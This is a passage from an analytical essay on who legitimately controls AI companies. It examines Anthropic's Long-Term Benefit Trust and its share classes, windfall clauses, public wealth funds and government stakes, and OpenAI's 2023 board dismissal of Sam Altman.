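But Congress created the Federal Reserve, gave it the goals of maximum employment and stable prices, and can change those goals or abolish it. Presidents nominate its governors and the Senate confirms them. Bernanke needed the Senate's approval for a second term as chair in 2010, and 30 senators voted against him. To join the trust, he needed only to be chosen by the existing trustees after they consulted the company. Congress can also judge the Federal Reserve partly by inflation and unemployment figures, but nobody publishes comparable figures for the long-term benefit of humanity.

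Courts, like the trust, value independence. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was a justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). But judges apply laws that other people wrote, hear both sides and usually explain important decisions in public. People who have been harmed can bring a case themselves, and California's voters decide whether to keep the state's senior judges. The Kenyan patient has no comparable right to a hearing before Anthropic's trustees.

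Foundations that own companies are a closer match, because they are private. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the nineteenth century. They show that a company can answer to a body with a mission and still succeed commercially for generations. Such guardians don't have to choose all their own successors. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's board.

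These foundations do have a financial stake, since dividends pay for their grants. More importantly, nobody relies on them to protect the public from the product. Government regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk may sell a new drug. Anthropic created its trust partly because laws had not kept pace with AI, so its trustees may have to make decisions that a Danish foundation can leave to the state.

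The best reply to Dahl is that trustees take no power away from voters. Legislatures can still regulate Anthropic, and without the trust its shareholders would elect the whole board. A democrat can therefore prefer the trust to ordinary shareholder control, as long as politicians do not use it as a reason to postpone regulation.

Trustees could also become more accountable without becoming less independent. A legislature could appoint some of them for long terms, as with central banks, or require them to explain their decisions in public. Delaware already lets a trust document name who can enforce the trust, so a company could give that role to a body that represents people at risk. The patient would still have no say in who became a trustee, but a body with a reason to defend her could take the trustees to court.

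## The case for judging control by how widely the gains are shared

The Kenyan patient has no part in choosing Anthropic's trustees, but she might not mind if AI cured her illness and doubled her income. On the last of the five accounts, good results largely justify power, so an arrangement that makes everyone much better off can be acceptable even if few people control it. Supporters can still care about who has control as a means to those results, and prefer whichever arrangement is most likely to spread the gains without causing a catastrophe.

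### Why a small share might be enough

Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons for sharing the gains that apply however rich the future is. The first is compensation for risk, which is why they think the girl in Azerbaijan should get a share. The second is insurance. Nobody knows which company or country will end up with the wealth, and an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so most people would gain from agreeing in advance to share the wealth.

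A third reason depends on growth. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost $304 trillion, nearly four times what the world produced in 2017. If output grew 75-fold, the same payments would take only 5% of it. How generous the people in charge were would then matter much less than whether they gave anything at all. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want a guaranteed minimum, an idea they call "epsilon-magnanimity" after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. The argument assumes that AI will make economies grow far faster than they did over the past century, when output per person doubled about every 35 years. At that pace, 75-fold growth would take more than 200 years.

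Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether political participation would keep its value. Participation brings more information into decisions and makes them more likely to reflect everyone's interests, and many people value it for its own sake. An AI system far more capable than people might gather the information and work out what everyone wants without a vote. They raise this only as a possibility. Even then, someone would have to check that the system was serving everyone's wishes and not just its owner's, and the power to check and correct it is a form of control.

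In his later paper on open global investment, Bostrom imagines a future in which AI lets people settle other stars. Someone who owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% would give up one galaxy, which might contain 100 billion stars, enough for everyone alive today to have at least 10 solar systems. He thinks this would satisfy most personal wants many times over, and that at least one of today's large investors in AI is probably slightly generous.

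Bostrom has several doubts about this argument. The wealth might never arrive, for example because others already have a claim to the stars. People, charities and governments that are generous now might behave differently after such an upheaval. Some people want to be richer than their neighbours, and no amount of wealth can make that possible for everyone. The prospect of such wealth may also seem too unrealistic to reassure a government that fears losing the race, so it might still take desperate steps to get a larger share.

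### Living well at someone else's discretion

Bostrom's generous investor also illustrates the main objection to judging power by its results. Everyone would have plenty, but only because one person chose to give it to them. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not being dominated. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but he must still take care not to displease him.

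Suppose an AI company gave every Kenyan $1,000 a year and could stop at any time. Families would come to depend on the money. A patient might hesitate to protest if the company released an AI system that endangered her hospital, and her government might hesitate to regulate the company. The larger the payments, the more power the company would gain from being able to stop them.

One reply is that people can have enforceable claims instead of gifts. A retired worker who depends on a company pension is not at the company's mercy if a court will make it pay. Pettit objects to unchecked power, not to every kind of dependence, so his theory allows for this. But a claim is only as secure as the rules behind it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the dividend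 had to go through the ordinary budget process. Alaskans could at least vote against the governor, but Kenyans would have no such remedy against an American company or legislature.

Benefit rights are therefore secure only if the people who hold them have some control over changes to the rules, either directly or through someone who answers to them. Even then, a secure income would not protect the patient from an attack on her hospital.

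Another reply is that poor people may care more about income than about a vote in a distant company. One vote among 8 billion would almost never change a decision, while a few hundred dollars could pay for medicine or a child's schooling. This is a strong argument against withholding the money until they also have a vote. But it does not show that they have agreed to trade a say for money, since nobody has offered them that choice. Votes are also more useful to a large group than to one person, because the group can use them to protect its payments.

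### What makes sharing binding

Companies and governments could share the gains in at least five ways, which differ in how easily someone could stop them.

| Mechanism | What makes it binding | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A contract between the company and a body that distributes the money | The company and that body, if they agree |
| Tax | A law | The legislature |
| Public fund that holds shares | A law, and the fund's ownership of the shares | The legislature |
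| Government stake | An agreement with the company, and ownership of the shares | The government, by selling |
| Free or cheap access | Usually only the company's own policy | The company |

Free access is the least secure way to share the gains. Unless a law or contract requires a company to offer a free chatbot, it can start charging or withdraw the service whenever it likes. Free access is also of little use to people without electricity or an internet connection.

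A tax binds companies whether or not they agree to it. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. But Seger and colleagues report a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories monopolise enormous profits.

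### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is meant to help in that situation. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate part of their profits if these become extremely large. The rate rises with each band of profit, as with income tax. The bands are percentages of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. These bands are an illustration, not a firm proposal.

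If a company's yearly pre-tax profits equaled 2% of world output, they would be $1.62 trillion at the 2017 output level of $81 trillion.

| Band (profits as a share of world output) | Company's profits in the band | Rate | Amount owed, as a share of world output | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% | $7.3 billion |
| 1–10% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | $162 billion |
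| Total | 2% | | 0.209% | $169.3 billion |

The company would owe a little over 10% of its profits. Shared equally among 7.6 billion people, that comes to about $22 each per year. If it all went to the poorest tenth, each person in that group would get about $220.

The payments would grow with the world economy. If output were 75 times larger, as in the $40,000 income example, a company with profits equal to 2% of it would owe about $1,670 per person. Paying everyone the full $40,000 would take 5% of world output, and one company would owe that much only if its profits exceeded 16% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm's profits passing 10%. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1%, and they found no firm in history that had reached 1%.

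The clause also raises much less if several companies split the profits. Two companies that each earned 1% of world output would together owe 0.018% of it, less than a tenth of what a single company earning 2% would owe. With these bands, the clause works mainly as insurance against one company becoming enormously rich, and governments would still need taxes to share the profits of a competitive industry.

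O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors can lawfully sign such a promise, because courts allow reasonable donations and judge them by their expected cost when the directors agreed to them. In a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) considered a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They estimated that its promise would cost about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

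That argument weakens as success becomes more likely. If the chance were 50%, the same calculation would give a cost of about $32 billion, which directors would find much harder to defend as an ordinary donation. A company should therefore sign while enormous profits still seem unlikely. The leading developers may have waited too long to rely on this argument, although the two that are public benefit corporations have more freedom to put the public ahead of profit.

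Once a company has signed, the body distributing the money could sue the company for failing to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to report lower profits, and suggest extending the promise to all of a company's affiliates. They also want the people who benefit to have some influence, perhaps by electing some of the distributor's decision-makers or by challenging its management in court. These rights would partly answer Pettit's objection, since the distributor could no longer treat the money as a favour, but they would give nobody a say in what the company released.

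### Public funds and government stakes

Some American politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The companies would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Texas and New Mexico have had public funds for decades and use them mainly to pay for education, according to Fortune (2026).

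The first payments might take a long time to arrive. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Paying out five per cent of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year, and the companies would have to pay the same amount to the owners of the other half of their shares, bringing the total to $700 billion a year. As Sanders acknowledged, many firms in the industry do not yet make a profit.

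The bill would also give the public control rights. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and try to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. But shareholders do not normally vote on releases, so the commission would have to work through the directors it helped to elect. According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

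President Trump has also suggested giving the American public "pieces" of AI companies. His government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for the AI plan (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). It would donate the shares to start a public wealth fund, so taxpayers would not have to buy them (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

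At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each person would get about $6 a year. A 5% stake would also carry few votes, so the fund would have little effect on either income or control unless other companies gave much more.

Supporters of public ownership value it for more than the money it brings in. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook its civic benefits. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that by October progressives were considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, looking ahead to the 2028 election.

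Opponents worry about how ownership would affect the government. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The bill bans the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could use other money. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

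A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest, as Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If Sanders's fund were worth $7 trillion, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost it $700 billion. Voters would notice smaller cheques, but might never hear of the attacks the rule prevented. The fund would give the public more power to refuse a dangerous release, but also a financial reason to allow it. Taxes create a similar temptation, but a weaker one if the government can raise money from many other industries.

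### People in countries with no AI industry

None of these American schemes would pay the Kenyan patient. Sanders's payments would go to everyone in America, Trump spoke of the American public, and OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake.

Sanders's argument for his fund is harder to confine to one country. He argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, and Kenyans contributed to that knowledge too. Seger and colleagues likewise see profit-sharing as a way to acknowledge the centuries of human effort behind the data that trains AI models. If the $350 billion were shared equally worldwide, each person would get about $43 a year.

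Countries without an AI industry may also have more to lose. Many poor countries have hoped to grow richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation may take away this advantage, and that unemployment in rich countries could reduce demand for what poor countries sell. A government in that position would have less tax revenue just as more of its people needed help, and it would have no large AI developer at home to tax.

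Bostrom suggests that the United States could tax AI profits and give some of the money as foreign aid, which might take less than 1% of the country's output in an extremely rich future. But Pettit's objection applies to gifts of this kind. The United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, in 2025, and people who had depended on its programmes had no vote on the decision. Free access to AI may not reach them either, since Bostrom expects that the American government might restrict sales of powerful AI abroad for security reasons.

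A windfall clause can pay people in any country, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over taxes. It also needs only the consent of individual companies, not a political majority. In the example above, each person would get about $14 for every $1 trillion of profit, slightly more than the roughly $10 per Kenyan from the equity that MacAskill would reserve for countries in good standing. A national fund could give people abroad a comparable claim if the law set aside a fixed share of the fund's income for them and let an international body sue for the money. Congress could still repeal that law, so the claim would be more secure in a treaty or contract that Congress could not easily cancel.

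## Who holds the votes at AI companies listed on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so people in many countries can now own part of the company. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. These investors got between 6% and 7% of the company, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they would generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote".

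At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board and seven founders decide nearly everything else put to a vote, so these two groups hold the power that shareholders usually have. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also sell shares to the public while their founders keep control, but they have no comparable trust. Anthropic is therefore a test of both the shareholder and trustee accounts of legitimate control.

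### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic amended its prospectus two days before its listing. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
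| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

General votes cover almost everything that shareholders decide, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. The founders hold 50.1% of these votes, so they can choose all three directors. They cannot fill the trust's four seats in an ordinary election.

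Class N includes the Anthropic shares held by Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in the company and supply its computing power. It also includes the shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes.

### How the founders' share works

Class F consists of a single share, controlled by seven founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to cast the share's votes, so any four of them can control the result, as Wise points out.

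If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the votes attached to the founders' share are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If 70% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, for example, the founders' 50.1% would also divide 70 to 30, and the proposal would pass. Public investors can therefore decide a vote, but only when the founders are deadlocked. Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority unless someone abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six could divide evenly.

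The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If the majority rule still applied with only three left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes at one of the world's most valuable companies.

Unlike most founders who keep control through special shares, Anthropic's founders do not have to keep many of their shares to do so. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total, and the seven founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

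| Part of their shares that the founders give away | Part of the company they still own | Their loss if a reckless release destroys $100 billion of its value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10 billion |
| 80% | 2% | $2 billion |
| 98% | 0.2% | $200 million |

Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes applies here, because the founders would bear less and less of the cost of their own mistakes. But they would also gain less from a profitable release, so the pledge weakens one selfish reason to hurry. Their decisions would depend more on their judgement, concern for their reputation and whatever else they want from running the company.

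Shareholders can give away shares and keep the votes. The contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus include two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### How far the trust controls the board

On paper, the trust could elect four directors who would vote to replace Dario Amodei, and the founders could not outvote them. The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX face no similar threat from a body they do not control.

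In practice, the trust's majority was weaker than this in the weeks before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, explained that the board had seven seats but only six directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by ordinary shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. The trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October.

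That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so the weakness came from their delay as much as from the rules. A right to elect most of the board gives trustees less control than it seems to if they are slow to use it.

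The founders also have some influence over whom the trust can choose. The board's nominating committee can reject one of the trust's choices and put it to a vote of employees, who hold the Class E shares. When the plan became public in September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

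Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company". It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. The trust's control therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can challenge the trust's choices.

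Employees know the company well, and many might support a cautious director, but they are not fully independent in such a dispute. They work for the managers whom the trust is supposed to check, and those who own ordinary shares gain if the share price rises. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. Someone who leaves for a rival because she thinks Anthropic has become reckless would therefore lose her vote.

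Boards usually appoint their own committees, so four trust directors voting together could probably replace Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The founders have ways to resist the trustees, but the trust's directors would be in a strong position if all their seats were filled and they voted together.

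### Stopping a release

The trustees do not run the company, so they would have to stop a model indirectly, through the directors they choose. To block the hospital-software model, they would have to find out about the planned release in time, then persuade their directors to oppose it or replace those who refused. If the nominating committee rejected a replacement, the employees' vote would take more time. The company might release the model before the trustees had finished.

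The charter that loops examined, which Anthropic amended in September, gave the trust advance notice of certain actions, including transfers of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but it isn't a veto. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), went further and reported that the trust could block important decisions. That fairly describes what its directors could do together. It is less certain that the trustees could stop a release themselves, and Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say.

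Companies with no votes also put some pressure on directors. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The chip maker Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in loans to cover the rent on Anthropic's chips. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% for loans issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Directors who delayed a lucrative model might put some of the company's funding at risk, even if every shareholder supported them. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contract, so outsiders cannot work out how much a delay would cost.

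### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, and four people held them in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and has served since the trust began in 2023.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke is a former head of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.

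A trustee who falls out with the others could soon lose her seat, because trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees have experience in health, security, economics and science, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. That matters if directors ask them whether a model's safeguards are good enough, although expert advisers could help.

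*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, they may gain from pleasing its managers even if they own no shares. Regulators face the same problem when their staff expect to work for the industry later, and some governments make officials wait before they can switch. The trust could adopt a similar rule.

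Two of the trust's original members, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, had stepped down by the time Cuéllar joined, and by October only Shah remained from the original group. Frequent changes make it harder for trustees to learn enough about the company to challenge it. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who studied the prospectus, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also casts doubt on those trustees' independence.

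### Whether the trust is powerless

While Anthropic was still a private company, critics doubted that its Long-Term Benefit Trust could do much. The main reasons given in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* were that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, and that what the company had revealed suggested shareholders could overrule, change or abolish the trust. Nothing public showed that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked.

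The complaint about secrecy was still largely true in October 2026. Four days before Anthropic released its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal described the trust's terms as undisclosed. On 26 October, the company filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement along with dozens of other documents, so investors and critics can now read the rules.

The charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" that, as loops had noticed, might bind the trust to choose directors in a certain way. Rijo's list of the filed documents includes an agreement among shareholders but nothing under that name. Private companies often have voting agreements that end when they list, so this one may no longer matter. The trustees have not published any account of their disagreements with the company, so outsiders can study their powers but not how they have used them.

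In the September charter, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. The trust's special share could become an ordinary one, but only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. He concluded that any way to abolish the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement itself, so the shareholders' kill switch that Fried and Reiter describe would be there.

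An earlier charter gives some idea of how large a majority the kill switch might need. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, from November 2025 changing the charter's provisions on the trust either depended on the holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares or needed 85% of the voting power.

The second route would work very differently now that the founders have a fixed 50.1%. If changing the trust still took 85% of general votes, public investors, with at most 49.9%, could not do it without the founders. The founders could block a change, but to make one they would need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70% of everyone else's votes. The 85% threshold dates from before the listing, so this calculation shows only how much the new share class shifts power.

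Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The critics were therefore right that others could override the trustees, but outside investors are no longer the main threat. The trust is now most vulnerable when the founders and employees jointly disagree with the trustees, which could well happen in a dispute over a model the company is eager to release.

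The trust still has some power. It can fill four seats without asking investors, its share has no expiry date, and changing the structure requires agreement from several groups. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But the trustees are not known to have forced a director out or stopped a release against the founders' wishes, so the trust has not yet passed the test of holding up under pressure.

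### What happens when the founders leave

After the Class F share disappears, public investors will have the deciding votes on general matters for the first time. They still won't be able to replace the whole board quickly, because directors will serve three-year terms and only about a third of them will face election each year.

Many American companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large ones now elect every director each year. Anthropic wants a staggered board because it has long worried that its technology might fall into the wrong hands. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose. But those rules leave a lot to the directors' judgement, and that person could choose directors who interpret them loosely.

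### How unequal the votes are

The founders' share changes how Anthropic compares with a project run by one government. Bostrom estimated the Gini coefficient for world share ownership, G, at 0.90 to 0.92. If seven people hold 50.1% of the votes and the remaining votes are distributed as unequally as world share ownership, the Gini coefficient for votes is 1 − 0.499(1 − G).

This is 1 − 0.499 × 0.10 = 0.950 with G at 0.90, and 1 − 0.499 × 0.08 = 0.960 with G at 0.92. The national project shared equally among Americans alone scored 0.96. By this measure, the founders' share removes nearly all of the advantage Bostrom claimed for open investment over a national project.

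The true figure for Anthropic is probably a little higher because the founders also own Class A shares. If they hold a tenth of those shares, they have about 55% of the votes, and the coefficient is between 0.955 and 0.964.

These figures cover only votes. The Class F share carries no right to profits, so it doesn't change how they are distributed. If the founders own 10% of the company and everyone else's shares follow the world pattern, with G at 0.91, the coefficient for profits is 1 − 0.90 × 0.09, or about 0.92. Someone who cares mainly about who gains has much less reason to object to the Class F share than someone who cares about who decides.

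The coefficient also hardly changes if the founders' share of the votes falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, even though they would lose their majority and united public investors could defeat them. It covers only general votes, so it leaves out the four directors whom no shareholder elects. At most five trustees choose those directors, which concentrates formal power more than the founders' share does. Because the trustees represent nobody, only their duty to the mission can justify that concentration.

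### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Meta develops its own AI models, and SpaceX owns xAI. The founders of all three companies have kept control through shares with extra votes. At Alphabet and Meta, each of the founders' special shares has ten votes, while an ordinary voting share has one. Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes.

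The table shows the founders' votes at each company and applies the same inequality formula.

| Company | Who has control | Part of the votes | Gini coefficient for votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% (2025) | 0.95–0.96 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | 0.96–0.97 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% (before it bought xAI) | About 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | 50.1%, not counting their Class A shares (November 2026) | 0.95–0.96 |

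Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX, far more than Zuckerberg's roughly 13% of Meta, before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Those deals will have changed Musk's percentage. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, his earlier stake gave him the strongest financial reason to avoid decisions that would destroy the company's value, although he also had the most freedom to make them.

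Zuckerberg's votes depend on the shares he owns. His special shares normally become ordinary ones when he sells or gives them away, and his portion of the votes shrinks when Meta issues new shares. But Meta would have to issue almost half as many ordinary shares as its present total before he lost his majority. Anthropic's founders have more secure control, because their 50.1% never falls when the company issues shares or when they give away most of their own.

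In other ways, Anthropic's founders have less power than those of Meta and Alphabet. No one founder controls the Class F share, and the founders can lose a dispute with the trust's directors. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and can replace any director who tries to dismiss him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer manage Alphabet from day to day, but they can also replace its directors if they vote together. All three companies fail the test of whether a body independent of the people in charge can replace them. Anthropic could pass it if the trust kept its four seats full and its directors were willing to act.

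### For and against founder control

Supporters of founder control say it lets a company accept a bad year rather than release a model early to meet a sales target, as it might if investors could remove its directors. Anthropic describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that they own roughly equal and fairly small parts of the company, so they would have had much less influence after the listing without special votes.

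Investors do not seem to mind companies having multiple share classes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

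That record does not prove that founder control causes good results. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy in, so these companies might have done well without founder control. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder grows old or loses touch. Above all, shareholders' returns don't measure harm to everyone else. An AI release that endangered hospitals could raise the share price for years before the damage became clear.

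Founder control also prevents a hostile takeover at Meta or SpaceX, but at Anthropic the trust already provides much of that protection. Someone who bought every Class A share could not elect a majority of the board, with or without the founders' share. The founders' votes mainly add a veto over mergers and other big changes that need shareholders' approval, but they also give the founders a way to resist the trustees.

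The best argument for the founders' share may therefore be that it balances the trust. Trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's arguably did, and founders who understand the technology could help to correct them. If the founders became reckless, the trustees could restrain them. This works only if the two groups are independent, so it matters that the founders helped to choose the first trustees, that a founder sits on the nominating committee and that a trustee has taken a job at the company.

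Founder control also protects the company from pressure by its investors, but it does not remove the pressure to keep up with rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it tells investors that it will fall behind if it does not succeed. He also concludes that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If the seven founders believe they must keep up, they may hurry as much as any shareholder would, and investors who wanted more caution could not vote them out.

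Someone who thinks founders have earned the right to run what they built may accept this, at least while the trust provides a check. Popular AI (2026) counters in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that a small group's judgements about safety and acceptable uses may shape the company's AI for years, and that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription gives anyone much say. Bostrom's model would at least let a foreign government or charity gain influence by investing, whereas at Anthropic even one that bought every share on sale would have to persuade the founders or the trustees.

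## Whether a charity's board has restrained OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees are not known to have defied the company's founders, but OpenAI has a longer record. A charity has controlled its business since 2019. In 2023 the charity's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, against the wishes of nearly all the staff, but he was reinstated within days. Two years later the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved a narrower form of the charity's control, including a power to halt the release of a model.

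### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept complete control. Investors could not elect or remove directors, and OpenAI warned them to think of their investment almost as a donation.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the board's chair, and he resigned. The four needed nobody else's consent, and Altman's dismissal took effect at once.

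Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

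Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on who ran OpenAI. In 2023 they still prevailed over the directors, who had the legal power, because they could leave and take most of the company's value with them. If everyone who signed the letter had gone, the directors would have been left with less than a tenth of the staff. Microsoft and the staff are examples of the "superstakeholders" described in the Harvard Law Review article.

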